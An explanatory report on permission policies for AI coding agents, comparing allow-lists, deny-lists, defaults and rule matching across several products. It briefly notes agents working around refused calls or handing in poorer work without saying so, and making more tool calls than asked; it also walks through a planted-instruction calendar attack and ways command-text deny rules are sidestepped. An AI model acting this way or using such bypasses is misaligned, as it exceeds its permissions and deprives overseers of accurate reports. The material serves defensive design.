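# Permission Policies for AI Agents: Allow-Lists, Deny-Lists and Whether People Can Read Them

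## What does a permission policy for an AI agent decide?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. In an example from *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a summary of what recent emails say about an event. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves messages and writes a text file, choosing each step as it goes. A permission policy decides whether each of those calls runs, waits for a person's approval or is refused. It consists of rules and a default for calls that no rule covers.

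*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) places agent permissions in the older tradition of access control lists and least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the access its work requires. Agent policies differ in how they handle calls that no rule covers. A strict policy refuses them all. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code instead combine rules that allow a call, ask the user about it or deny it. This suits varied work, but two rules can conflict over the same call, and a person reading the policy may not be able to tell what it permits.

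### From request to result

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a code repository. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, and other code carries the request out. This request, called a tool call, consists mainly of a tool's name and a set of arguments. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the name is `get_weather` and the arguments are a city and a temperature unit. A coding agent's most powerful tool is usually a shell, which runs typed commands. Claude Code's shell tool is called Bash, so to run a JavaScript project's tests, the model would request Bash with the command `npm test`.

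The ordinary program that receives the request is the harness. *ActPlane* (2026), a proposal for enforcing agent policies through the operating system, describes harnesses as software layers around the model that improve its performance and enforce constraints on it. Some tools are part of the harness, and others come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. According to *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, the agent's side sends a `tools/list` request to get each tool's name, description and expected arguments, then uses `tools/call` to invoke one. The specification makes tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model may find and invoke them on its own judgement. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but lets whoever builds the agent decide how.

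The permission check happens after the model requests a call and before the harness runs it. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe the whole sequence for a harness they built. The harness first puts the model's requests into a standard form and returns an error message for any that are malformed. It then decides how to handle each remaining call and records the decision. An allowed call joins the batch for execution. A call that needs approval goes to the person or host application, which can confirm or cancel it. The harness doesn't run a denied call, and it tells the model that the call was denied. After running the approved batch, the harness cleans up the results, adds them to the model's context and starts the next round.

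A refusal therefore ends the call but not the task. The model reads the denial and may try another way to reach the same goal, and the policy must then decide on that call too. In Claude Code, if a person refuses a call with a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues working. A refusal without a comment in the main conversation stops the agent's turn.

The approval prompt is also where many rules begin. In Anthropic's example for `npm test`, the person sees the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and four options. They can approve this call only, refuse it, switch to a mode in which a classifier model reviews actions in their place, or approve it and stop further prompts for `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any text. The last option saves a rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the repository, even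 if the person only wanted to get past the interruption.

### The policy as a function

A policy is, in mathematical terms, a function. For a tool $t$, arguments $a$ and context $s$ (the current mode or working directory, for instance) it returns one decision:

$$D(t, a, s) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{ask}, \text{deny}\}$$

Jin and colleagues treat the policy as a fourth input, which is equivalent once the policy is fixed. The function must return a decision for every possible call, including calls to tools that did not exist when the author wrote the rules. No finite list of specific rules can cover every call, so every policy needs a default, even if its author hasn't thought about one.

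Each rule contributes a piece of the function. In the formalism of *Agentao* a rule has a test on the tool's name, a test on the arguments, a test on the state of the session, and an outcome; it matches a call when all three tests succeed. Everyday rules are simpler. Claude Code's take the form `Tool(specifier)` under a heading of allow, ask or deny, so a rule has a decision, a tool and usually a condition on what the tool receives. Consider a policy with one rule for the agent in the repository:

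- Decision: allow
- Tool: Bash
- Condition: the command is `npm test`, alone or with further options after it
- Default: ask

With this policy the agent can run the tests as often as it likes, and everything else waits for a person. Changing only the default gives a very different policy:

| Call | Default ask | Default deny | Default allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | runs | runs | runs |
| `npm install` | waits for a person | refused | runs |
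| `git push` | waits for a person | refused | runs |

In the last column, the rule has no effect because the agent could have run the tests without it. A reader who sees only the rule cannot tell which column applies.

Real defaults are rarely this uniform. In *Agentao*, when no rule matches a call, the harness asks for confirmation if the tool requires it and otherwise allows the call. Claude Code's default depends on the type of tool and the permission mode, and some calls, such as file reads inside the working directory, normally need no approval.

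### Why an instruction is not a policy

Developers also write restrictions in prose. *ContextCov* (2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories that carry instruction files for agents, under names such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. A line in one of these files might tell the agent never to push to the main branch. The harness loads the line into the model's context, which makes a push less likely. But if the model requests the push anyway, nothing checks the request against the instruction. Anthropic describes its instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". The harness applies permission rules after the model makes a request, whatever the model has concluded.

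Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says that for things that must never happen, "an instruction is the wrong tool". Claude follows a prompted rule most of the time, but it can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or because of prompt injection, where an attacker steers the agent against its user's wishes by planting text in material it will read. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in the description of a calendar event. The agent had a calendar tool and a tool for running code on the user's machine, and the two together were enough for an attack. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that telling models to ignore all instructions they come across would not solve this, because an agent has to follow some of them, such as those in tool documentation.

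*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared telling a model which tools it may use with enforcing those limits in software. It gave three models 200 tasks, each written to tempt the model into using a tool outside its role. In one, an agent with an analytics role reads a message from someone who claims to be the chief financial officer and demands an urgent $5,000 refund. With no guidance, the models picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others, the rate fell to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a program between the models and the tools removed the forbidden tools, the rate was zero.

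The zero follows from the design, since a model cannot select a tool it does not have. The other figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the models were small or, by late 2026, old, the tasks were adversarial, and the set-up forced the model to choose a tool. In a separate run, Uppala let the models decline and gave them requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool 99% of the time, compared with 13% for Llama. So a written list can work well with one model and badly with another, and the person who writes it has no guarantee that the model will follow it.

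An agent program can enforce a policy both when it selects the tools to show the model and when the model calls one. Uppala's program filters the tools the model sees, then checks each call in case the model names a tool it was never shown. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a rule that denies only certain commands leaves the tool visible and blocks the matching calls. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can mark a tool as read-only, but the protocol defines such labels as hints, because a dishonest server could put the same mark on a tool that deletes files. A policy may use such a hint if the user trusts the server.

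### Limits outside the policy

Besides rules about calls, credentials also restrict what an agent can do. When the agent runs `git push`, the command presents a credential to the service that hosts the code, and that service checks what the account may do. If the account can only read, the push fails even though the policy allowed it. If the account can write to forty repositories, a rule in the harness may be the only thing that keeps the agent to one of them. Similarly, according to Model Context Protocol, an MCP server may limit the tools it offers to those the caller's credentials permit.

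Rules determine what the harness will run for the model, and credentials determine what an outside service will accept. Any access an agent gets through either is a grant. The agent's effective permissions are what it can do once every rule, default, account right and other limit is applied. These limits include any sandbox, which is a set of restrictions on files and network that the operating system enforces. Someone who reads only the policy can overestimate or underestimate the agent's effective permissions. The policy may allow actions that an account forbids, and it may miss actions that never pass through the harness as separate calls. *ActPlane* gives the example of a `git commit` inside a script the agent wrote earlier.

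### Three designs

The policies in use and under discussion fall into three designs, which differ in the rules they contain and in their default.

- An allow-list has allow rules only, and the harness denies every call that no rule matches. This is default-deny.
- A deny-list has deny rules only, and the harness runs every call that no rule matches. This is default-allow.
- A layered policy combines allow rules with deny rules, and often with ask rules, over a default that may be any of the three decisions.

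The test-running policy above becomes an allow-list if its default changes from ask to deny. Anthropic's documented settings for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can approximate each design. Approving specific tools and selecting the mode `dontAsk`, which turns prompts into refusals, comes close to an allow-list, although some calls that never need approval still run. Disallowing specific tools and selecting the mode `bypassPermissions` comes close to a deny-list. A settings file with allow, ask and deny rules makes a layered policy. Anthropic also warns that approving only the file-reading tool does not confine an agent to reading if the developer selects `bypassPermissions`. Claude Code still approves shell commands and file edits because that mode makes allow the default.

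The types of rules in a settings file are therefore a poor guide to how the policy works. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* reproduce the instructor's own Claude Code settings, which look layered because they contain both allow and deny rules. However, one allow rule approves every Bash command, and about twenty deny rules then block disasters such as a forced push or the deletion of the home directory, so for shell commands the policy is a deny-list. The instructor defends this by saying that all the important work is already committed and pushed, and tells students not to start with these settings.

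### What it means to be able to read a policy

Legibility is how well a person can predict a policy's decisions, and the effect of changing a rule, by reading it. Three tests of legibility are whether the reader can predict the decision on a particular call, list what the policy allows, and predict which decisions will change if somebody adds a rule.

A person may pass one test and fail another. People can practise predicting a single decision. A University of Maryland course on Claude Code expects students to trace a specific tool call through allow, ask and deny rules and to predict which setting takes precedence in a conflict. Listing everything a policy allows is harder because the reader has to consider all the possible calls, not just one. Claude Code has a dialog that shows every rule and the settings file it came from, but the reader still has to work out which calls those rules allow.

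The third test matters whenever someone edits a policy. Christodorescu and colleagues call for policy languages that allow formal reasoning about how each addition changes an agent's overall privilege. Adding a rule to an allow-list can only widen what the agent may do, and adding one to a deny-list can only narrow it. In a layered policy, a new allow rule may change nothing, because in many systems, including Claude Code, a matching deny rule overrides it.

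### Why agents make this harder

An ordinary program does what its developer wrote, so a reviewer can inspect the code to see which permissions it needs. An agent has no fixed list of actions, because the model composes its calls during the task, and one shell tool alone accepts an endless variety of commands. MCP servers can also change the tools they offer. Michael and Roesner describe agents as nondeterministic, with an arbitrary range of actions, and note that the right permission differs between users. For example, one traveller wants a specialist booking service to receive their passport details, while another wants no website to have them.

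Models also make more tool calls than a request requires. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models requests in eight settings such as banking and healthcare, with no outside limit on the tools, and compared their calls with the smallest set sufficient for each request. "Check my balance" needs one call, but an agent may also fetch transaction history and card details. All seven models exceeded the minimum, by about 0.7 calls per request on average. Precise requests produced almost no excess, while vague ones increased the scope 2.7-fold. The standard is deliberately strict, and a user might welcome some of the extra calls. But nobody attacked these models or tried to mislead them, so a policy has to account for excess calls even in normal operation.

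A person could approve every call, but Michael and Roesner note that people who face too many prompts often grant more than they should. Their survey of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents found that the commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and review by another language model, with little information about how that model decides. Rules written in advance avoid both problems, as long as the person relying on them can work out what they allow.

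## What should happen when no rule matches?

Eventually a call will arrive that the policy's author didn't foresee, and the default determines whether it is allowed. The traditional answer in computer security is to refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls this principle fail-safe defaults and credits it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, states the principle as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody has access to anything at first, and the designer writes down the conditions for granting it.

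### Which way mistakes fall

Saltzer and Schroeder argue that designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought. If access requires a rule, the system refuses access to those objects, and whoever needed it soon complains. A system that allows access unless a rule forbids it leaves them open, and the mistake can go unnoticed because people rarely attempt improper access in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder also think deny rules put the designer in the wrong frame of mind, since a careful design needs reasons for granting access, not for withholding it.

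Anthropic's *MCP connector*, the documentation for a feature that links Claude to outside MCP servers, gives an example allow-list and deny-list for a calendar server. The allow-list turns every tool off by default, then enables `search_events` and `create_event`. The deny-list keeps the default setting, with every tool on, and disables `delete_all_events` and `share_calendar_publicly`.

If the author mistypes a tool's name, Anthropic's interface logs a warning on its own side but returns no error. An allow-list entry for `search_event` enables nothing, so the assistant can't search the calendar and the first user reports the problem. If the mistake is in a deny-list, such as an entry for `delete_all_event`, the assistant can still delete every event, and the author's tests probably won't reveal it.

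This argument covers rules that are missing or match too little. A rule that matches too much has the opposite effect:

| | Rule missing or too narrow | Rule too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | useful call refused | harmful call runs |
| Deny-list | harmful call runs | useful call refused |

Default-deny protects a policy author who forgets a case, but it does not limit an allow rule that is too broad. The UT Austin instructor's rule approving every Bash command would still approve them all if the default were deny. Overly broad rules are common for shell commands because it is hard to write a rule that matches exactly the intended calls.

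An omission in a deny-list is more dangerous with agents than it was in 1975, which strengthens one half of Saltzer and Schroeder's argument, though agents weaken the other half. Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that a gap in a deny-list could sit unused for a long time. But agents make calls that nobody asked for even when nobody is attacking them, as Zhang and colleagues found, and an attacker who controls something the agent reads can steer it towards the gap.

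But refusals may be harder to notice. A person who can't open a file knows it, but when the harness refuses an agent's call, the agent may work around the refusal or hand in poorer work without mentioning it, so the policy's author never learns that a rule was missing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a mode that notifies the user when an action is blocked and lists the action in its permissions dialog, where the user can approve a retry. An allow-list needs a report like this for people to find its mistakes quickly.

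### A tool that appears overnight

MCP servers regularly lead to calls that no rule anticipates. According to Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, developers with servers in its public directory can add, change or remove tools without resubmitting. Anthropic schedules no further review, and Claude picks up the new tools the next time it connects. A server can also notify Claude Code of tool changes while the connection is open.

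Suppose the calendar server's developer adds two tools one night. `find_free_time` suggests slots for a meeting, and `transfer_calendar` hands the whole calendar to another account. The next morning, a user asks the agent to find an hour with a colleague. One invitation in the calendar contains planted instructions to transfer the calendar to a stranger.

Under default-deny, the policy allows only `search_events` and `create_event`, so the harness refuses both new tools and the attack fails. But the agent has to work out the free hour from search results, which takes a few more calls.

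Under default-allow, the deny rules name the two destructive tools that existed when the author wrote them. Neither new tool is on the list, so both run. The agent finds a slot at once, and if it follows the planted text, it transfers the calendar to the stranger, even though nobody decided to allow transfers.

Under default-ask, the harness stops to ask the user at the first call to each new tool. A user who asked for a meeting slot and sees a request to transfer the calendar has a good chance of spotting the problem, unless they approve prompts out of habit. They might approve `find_free_time` permanently, which adds a rule for it. If nobody is there to answer, the harness has to wait, refuse the call or approve it.

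The default matters only if no rule matches the new tool. In Claude Code, the single allow rule `mcp__calendar__*` covers every tool from a server called calendar, including tools the server adds later. Writing this rule means choosing default-allow for that server, regardless of the rest of the policy. Claude Code ignores an allow rule that covers all MCP servers at once, but accepts deny and ask rules that broad.

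Another solution is to keep the list of tools from changing. When the set of tools is fixed, denying some of them has the same effect as allowing only the rest, so the choice between an allow-list and a deny-list makes no difference until new tools are added. A beta feature of Anthropic's connector lets developers pin a copy of a server's tool list, so that Claude receives exactly those tools. Anthropic advises deny-listing write and destructive tools when building a read-only assistant, but without pinning, the assistant stops being read-only as soon as the server adds another write tool.

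For business customers, OpenAI freezes the list of tools by default. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, once an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT works from a snapshot of its tools and their inputs. New tools start disabled, and the administrator can compare changed tools side by side with the old versions. The snapshot also helps when a tool keeps its name but gets new inputs, which a rule about names would miss. However, calls can fail when the live server no longer matches the snapshot. Refusing these calls is safe, but the administrator may not learn of the problem, because users who see the error get no prompt to report it and OpenAI doesn't notify administrators that an app needs review.

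OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes three settings that some apps offer for future actions, allowing all of them, only those that read, or none. The read-only setting works if the app's actions are sorted correctly into reads and writes. None of these methods works for a shell, because nobody can list every command an agent might write.

### The case against refusing everything else

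Strict default-deny stops legitimate work. For example, an overnight job that updates a project's dependencies may need one command that nobody listed. The harness refuses the command, and the developer finds the job unfinished in the morning. This problem is common enough to have its own heading in Anthropic's documentation on permission modes. Anthropic suggests adding allow rules or starting the job in auto mode, which replaces default-deny with a classifier model that decides about unlisted calls.

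The lists also get long. One rule can't safely cover every use of a program that runs other programs, such as Devbox, which runs commands inside a prepared development environment. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(devbox run *)` would approve running the tests, but also any other command placed after `run`, including one that deletes files. Anthropic therefore tells users to write a separate rule for each inner command.

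An author who keeps hitting refusals can easily avoid them by writing a broad allow rule. The policy still denies by default, but that doesn't protect against an allow rule that is too broad. The evidence that people do this is anecdotal. In a post on AWS tools, a Cloud Security Alliance contributor describes starting with full administrator access and narrowing it later, though that concerns cloud accounts, not agent rules. OpenAI warns administrators against enabling unwanted actions just to make a control available. When a Claude Code session enters auto mode, the harness suspends allow rules such as a blanket approval of Bash or of anything run through Python, and it restores them when the session leaves that mode. These precautions suggest that the vendors expect over-broad rules, but they don't show how often people write them.

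Saltzer and Schroeder's own list of principles supports the objection. Under "psychological acceptability", they require protection to be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly, and they warn that users who have to translate their aims into a very different language will make errors. A long allow-list of command patterns fails that requirement. A fair comparison should therefore use the policies people will actually keep after a few weeks of interruptions. A strict default with three broad exceptions can be weaker than a default of asking the user with narrow rules.

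### What practitioners advise

A short deny-list avoids most of these problems. A few actions are both disastrous and easy to name, such as a forced push or the deletion of a home directory, so the list takes minutes to write and rarely interrupts anyone. In Claude Code, deny rules also still block calls when someone switches to `bypassPermissions`. According to Anthropic, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then the permission mode, and then allow rules, so this mode approves most calls before the harness reaches the allow rules.

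In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, calls a short list of hard denies a reasonable first step for a team just getting started. But for an agent with a terminal he prefers an allow-list, because "a coding agent will always find the command you didn't think to forbid."

A team that writes its own deny-list should expect gaps, since Anthropic, which builds Claude Code, is still adding to the actions that its auto mode blocks by default. The classifier in auto mode is a model, not a list of patterns, but Anthropic publishes the more than forty kinds of action it blocks by default. Version 2.1.257 added requests for credentials from a cloud machine's internal metadata service, and version 2.1.261 added posting links to public sharing services when the URL itself contains the content.

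Thakker's policy is less strict than the word "allow-list" suggests. The agent may run the project's build, test, lint and format tools, use read-only git commands and edit files inside the repository, and "anything else asks first". The policy forbids some actions outright, such as pushing to a protected branch or changing the policy itself. This report calls that a layered policy with a default of ask. He also wants several limits enforced elsewhere, through branch protection in version control and network rules in the firewall, so that they hold if the agent gets around the command policy. Used this way, a deny-list provides minimum protection beneath another default, so it doesn't have to be complete.

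Gee Rittenhouse, an AWS vice president, and Eric Johnson, a fellow at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, endorse default-deny more strongly. They and three AWS specialists wrote a chapter on securing agents, and Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that they call default-deny on tool calls the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. Their main reason is that a control must not depend on the model, because prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". In *Agentic security*, an AWS post about the chapter, Rittenhouse adds that the same prompt can produce an acceptable response one time and a violation the next, so a single assessment isn't enough.

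Monitoring can't fill the gap at first either. The chapter recommends that teams collect at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before they tune their detection rules, and Help Net Security notes that the riskiest agents are running during that month. A default-deny check works from the first day. AWS sells policy enforcement for agents, so it has a commercial interest, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its products. The chapter recommends sending high-impact actions to a person and letting low-impact ones run unattended when the system's confidence is high, rather than refusing everything unusual.

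### How products mix defaults

The table shows what Claude Code does in each permission mode, which applies to the whole session, when no rule matches. It is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and current documentation, and leaves out special treatment for some sensitive files and for deletions of critical directories.

| Mode | Read a file in the project | Edit a file in the project | Run a shell command that changes something |
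|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | runs | asks | asks |
| `acceptEdits` | runs | runs | asks, except for common file commands |
| `plan` | runs | blocked until the user approves a plan | a classifier decides, or the harness asks |
| `auto` | runs | runs | a classifier decides |
| `dontAsk` | runs | refused | refused |
| `bypassPermissions` | runs | runs | runs |

The same settings file can therefore give a default of ask, deny or allow, depending on a mode that the user can often change with a keystroke. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in `auto` unless a setting selects another mode or `auto` is unavailable. For most shell commands, a model now judges each call by default, so a reader can't work out the decision from the rules alone.

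In every mode, Claude Code normally runs a built-in set of shell commands without a prompt because it treats them as read-only. The set includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find` and the forms of git that only read. Users can't edit the set, but they can add an ask or deny rule for a command in it. The set is one reason `dontAsk` only approximates an allow-list. Anthropic recommends that mode for automated test runs that need an "exact allowlist", and its example approves only `npm test` and the file-reading tool. An agent with those settings could still run `grep` across the project.

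When nobody is present, Claude Code denies calls that need approval unless a rule or the surrounding program approves them. Since version 2.1.302, runs started by a script begin in Manual mode unless their author chooses another. Some prompts expire even when a person is nominally present. If Claude tries to delete a critical directory in `auto` or `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code shows a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody answers. After three such prompts expire, it denies further deletions of this kind without asking until the user sends another message.

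Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, reaches similar results by another method, a set of default rules described in Google's *Policy engine*. These rules generally allow tools that only read, such as `read_file`, and require a person's approval for tools that write, such as `write_file` and the shell. When no person is present, the harness denies any call that needs approval. A mode called `yolo` adds a rule that allows every tool.

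Since these defaults are rules, an author can override them or add others. Google gives an example rule that requires the user's approval for each call to any tool from any MCP server. Unless another rule overrode it, calls to `transfer_calendar` would need approval from the day the tool was added.

Both products treat reading as safe. A read doesn't change anything, but it can bring planted instructions and secrets into the model's context. Rittenhouse and Johnson say the risk concentrates in agents that combine sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, and an agent can acquire the first two just by reading. Allowing reads by default therefore makes sense mainly when the policy controls what the agent can send out. Thakker would also bar the agent from files that hold credentials, even inside its own project. In Claude Code, that takes an explicit deny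 rule such as `Read(./.env)`, because the agent can read such files by default.

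## What does a rule match?

The rule `Read(./.env)` matches a call by its tool and a file path. Other rules in Claude Code match on as little as a tool's name or as much as the full text of a shell command:

| Level | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tool | `Bash` | every shell command |
| Server | `mcp__calendar__*` | every tool from the calendar server |
| Argument value | `Agent(model:opus)` | starting a subagent, a helper agent, with the model set to `opus` |
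| File path | `Read(./.env)` | reading the file `.env` in the current folder |
| Web domain | `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | fetching a page from example.com |
| Command text | `Bash(npm run build)` | that exact command |

### Tools, servers and arguments

A rule on a tool's name suits a tool with one purpose. Allowing `search_events` by name permits only calendar searches, whereas allowing Bash by name permits nearly everything. The rule must use the tool's real name, which may differ from the label shown on screen. Claude Code displays `TaskStop` as "Stop Task", for example, and a rule for `Stop Task` matches nothing. Claude Code warns at startup when a deny or ask rule contains such a label.

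A wildcard can narrow a rule for a whole server. `mcp__github__get_*` covers only the GitHub server's tools whose names begin with `get_`, but the rule's author then relies on the server's developer to name tools honestly. Gemini CLI also accepts a rule for one tool name across all servers. An allow rule of this kind would approve a tool with that name even on a server the author has never heard of. Google warns against underscores in server names because Gemini CLI would misidentify where the name ends, and security rules could then "fail silently".

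Rules on argument values could let an agent issue small refunds but not large ones, or email colleagues but not strangers, but tools support such rules unevenly. Gemini CLI turns a call's arguments into one string and tests it against a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters. Claude Code compares one argument with one value, and only in deny and ask rules, because a safe value for one argument doesn't make the whole call safe. It compares the value exactly as the model wrote it, so `Agent(model:opus)` matches the short name `opus` but not the model's full identifier, and `Agent(model:*)` doesn't match a call that leaves the model out.

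For tools from MCP servers, Claude Code accepts argument rules only as deny rules passed on the command line, and skips them in a settings file. An author can therefore allow `create_event` but cannot write an allow rule that limits it to events inviting only colleagues. The code editor Zed has a similar gap. According to its *Tool Permissions*, a user can permanently approve an MCP tool only as a whole, while the approval prompt may offer a narrower pattern for other tools. Even a regular expression over all the arguments tests only one call at a time, so it could limit each refund to two digits but couldn't stop an agent from issuing fifty of them.

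### Paths and domains

The files that a path pattern matches depend on where the pattern starts. In Claude Code, a pattern that begins with two slashes starts at the root of the file system, and one that begins with `~/` starts at the user's home folder. A pattern that begins with a single slash starts at a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule. In a project's shared settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` covers the project's own `secrets` folder. In the user's personal settings, the same rule covers `~/.claude/secrets` instead. A pattern with no slash or tilde at the front starts at the current folder.

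Path rules also depend on the tool. Claude Code accepts the rule `Grep(docs/**)` but never matches a search against it, so an author has to write `Read(docs/**)` to keep the search tool out of `docs`. A `Read` deny rule covers Claude's file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading a named file, such as `cat`. It doesn't cover a script that opens the file itself.

Domain rules compare host names. In Claude Code, `example.com` covers only that host, and `*.example.com` covers its subdomains but not example.com itself. `example.*` matches example.org but not example.evil.com, because an attacker could register the second address. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex, its coding agent, also has a pattern that covers a domain and its subdomains, `**.example.com`. Zed tests a regular expression against the whole web address. Its sample configuration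 allows `github\.com`, which matches any address containing "github.com", even one on another site, unless the author ties the pattern to the start of the address.

A domain doesn't show who wrote a page or what the agent sends when it requests one. For example, github.com hosts both the user's own code and text from strangers. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a partial solution in its VS Code editor. In an older harness that Microsoft will remove in February 2027, the user approves contacting a site separately from adding its content to the model's context. A policy can therefore allow a request but hold the reply for review.

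A `WebFetch` rule covers only the `WebFetch` tool, so an agent with a shell can still fetch pages by other means. Codex's domain rules cover more when the user turns them on, because they apply to the network traffic of every program that a command starts.

### The same words in four products

Nearly all the useful detail in a shell call is in one argument, the command, so rules for shell calls have to match text. For example, a rule might name `git push`, which uploads changes to a shared repository. Under OpenAI's *Rules* and the *permissions.json reference* for Cursor, another code editor with a built-in agent, that rule matches any command that begins with those words. In Claude Code it matches only the exact command `git push`, and in Zed it matches any command that contains those words.

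| Rule | `git push` | `git push origin main` | `echo git push` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: `Bash(git push)` | matches | no match | no match |
| Codex: `["git", "push"]` | matches | matches | no match |
| Cursor: `git push` | matches | matches | no match |
| Zed: `git push` | matches | matches | matches |

The last command only prints the words. A deny rule in Zed would block it, and an allow rule would approve it.

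In Claude Code, a rule needs an asterisk to cover further arguments. `Bash(git push *)` matches `git push` alone or with anything after it. The space before the asterisk matters, because `Bash(ls *)` covers only the file-listing command `ls`, while `Bash(ls*)` also covers `lsof`, a different program. An asterisk in the middle is riskier. In `Bash(git * main)`, it also stands for the git operation, so a rule that appears to be about the main branch matches `git push origin main` as well as `git merge main`. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included this rule in a sample allow-list, next to a deny rule for pushes. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules of this shape, since the asterisk also covers an option that makes git run another program.

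### One command through Claude Code and Codex

Agents often join several commands into one line. A rule that allows `npm test` shouldn't approve whatever follows it, so both harnesses try to take the line apart. Suppose each has a policy that allows `npm test` and refuses `git push`, and the model requests this:

`NODE_ENV=test npm test && git push origin main`

The first item sets an environment variable, a named value that programs can read. The `&&` operator runs the second command if the first succeeds. In Claude Code, the allow rule is `Bash(npm test *)` and the deny rule is `Bash(git push *)`.

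1. Claude Code splits the line at `&&`. It also splits at other separators, such as semicolons, pipes and line breaks.
2. It removes `NODE_ENV=test` from the first part, because it treats that variable as safe. It would also remove certain wrappers, such as `timeout 30`, which stops a command after 30 seconds.
3. It compares each part with the patterns. `npm test` matches the allow rule, and `git push origin main` matches the deny rule.
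4. One denied part is enough, so it refuses the whole line and the tests don't run either.

Codex's rules determine which commands may run outside its sandbox. Each rule pairs a list of words with a decision, such as `["npm", "test"]` with `allow` or `["git", "push"]` with `forbidden`.

1. Codex receives the call as three arguments: `bash`, the option `-lc`, and the whole line as a single piece of text.
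2. It checks whether the line contains only plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. The variable assignment fails this check, so Codex doesn't split the line.
3. It compares the three arguments with its rules, word by word from the start. Neither pattern begins with `bash`, so neither matches.
4. The sandbox and the approval settings decide instead.

Without `NODE_ENV=test`, Codex would have split the line into `["npm", "test"]` and `["git", "push", "origin", "main"]`, matched the second part to a forbidden rule and refused the whole line. Redirecting the output to a file, using a wildcard or writing a loop would also have prevented the split.

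OpenAI calls this handling conservative. That is right for allow rules, because a complicated script isn't approved just because it contains an approved command. But the forbidden rule stops matching too. In the usual configuration, the sandbox blocks network access and Codex asks before running a command that needs it, so the user may be asked to approve a push that the rule should have blocked. If the user has switched off both the sandbox and approvals, the push goes ahead.

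Codex compares whole words, so a rule for `ls` doesn't match `lsof`. Word order still matters, and in OpenAI's example, a rule for `gh pr view`, which shows a proposed code change on GitHub, doesn't match when an option comes between `pr` and `view`. A rule also checks only the first words of a command, so anything can follow them. One rule that OpenAI (2026) published from its own use of Codex allows `kubectl get`, a command for inspecting servers, to help with debugging. The rule also matches requests for the servers' stored passwords, which succeed if the account may read them.

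Claude Code interprets more of the shell, so it needs more special cases. `Bash(find *)` appears to approve every use of the file-search program `find`, but Claude Code doesn't apply it to uses that delete files or run other commands. The Devbox rule, `Bash(devbox run *)`, has no such exception, and a reader can't see this difference in the rules themselves. When Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it won't treat it as read-only, and it always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters.

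GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* takes a simpler approach for software built on its Copilot agent. The parser splits the line, drops variable assignments and keeps only the name of each program, which for the example gives `npm` and `git`. This handles `NODE_ENV=test`, but when a line contains several commands, `git push` and `git status` both become `git`. If the parser finds no program name, the harness denies the call unless a rule matches the full command exactly.

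### What the text leaves out

All of these methods match an incomplete description of an action. The command `npm test` runs whichever script the project's configuration file names. If the agent edits that file, the same command can run something else, and the allow rule still matches. There are also many ways to write the same operation in a shell, so a deny rule that matches text blocks the usual form of a command but not every command with the same effect.

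Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule for Bash covers the form that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft calls automatic approval of terminal commands in VS Code "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Cursor says much the same of its allow-lists. GitHub forbids developers to treat its parser's output as proof that a command is safe. These companies have reason to present their controls as strong, so their agreement is some evidence that the limits are real.

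When a deny rule misses a command, the policy's other rules and its default determine what happens. If the default is to ask, the user still sees a prompt, but under the UT Austin instructor's blanket approval of Bash, the command runs. UT Austin's slides describe deny patterns on command text as "guardrails against accidents", which seems fair. An agent about to force a push by mistake will probably write the command in the usual way, and the rule will stop it. An agent that is following planted instructions, or trying another route after a refusal, may write it differently.

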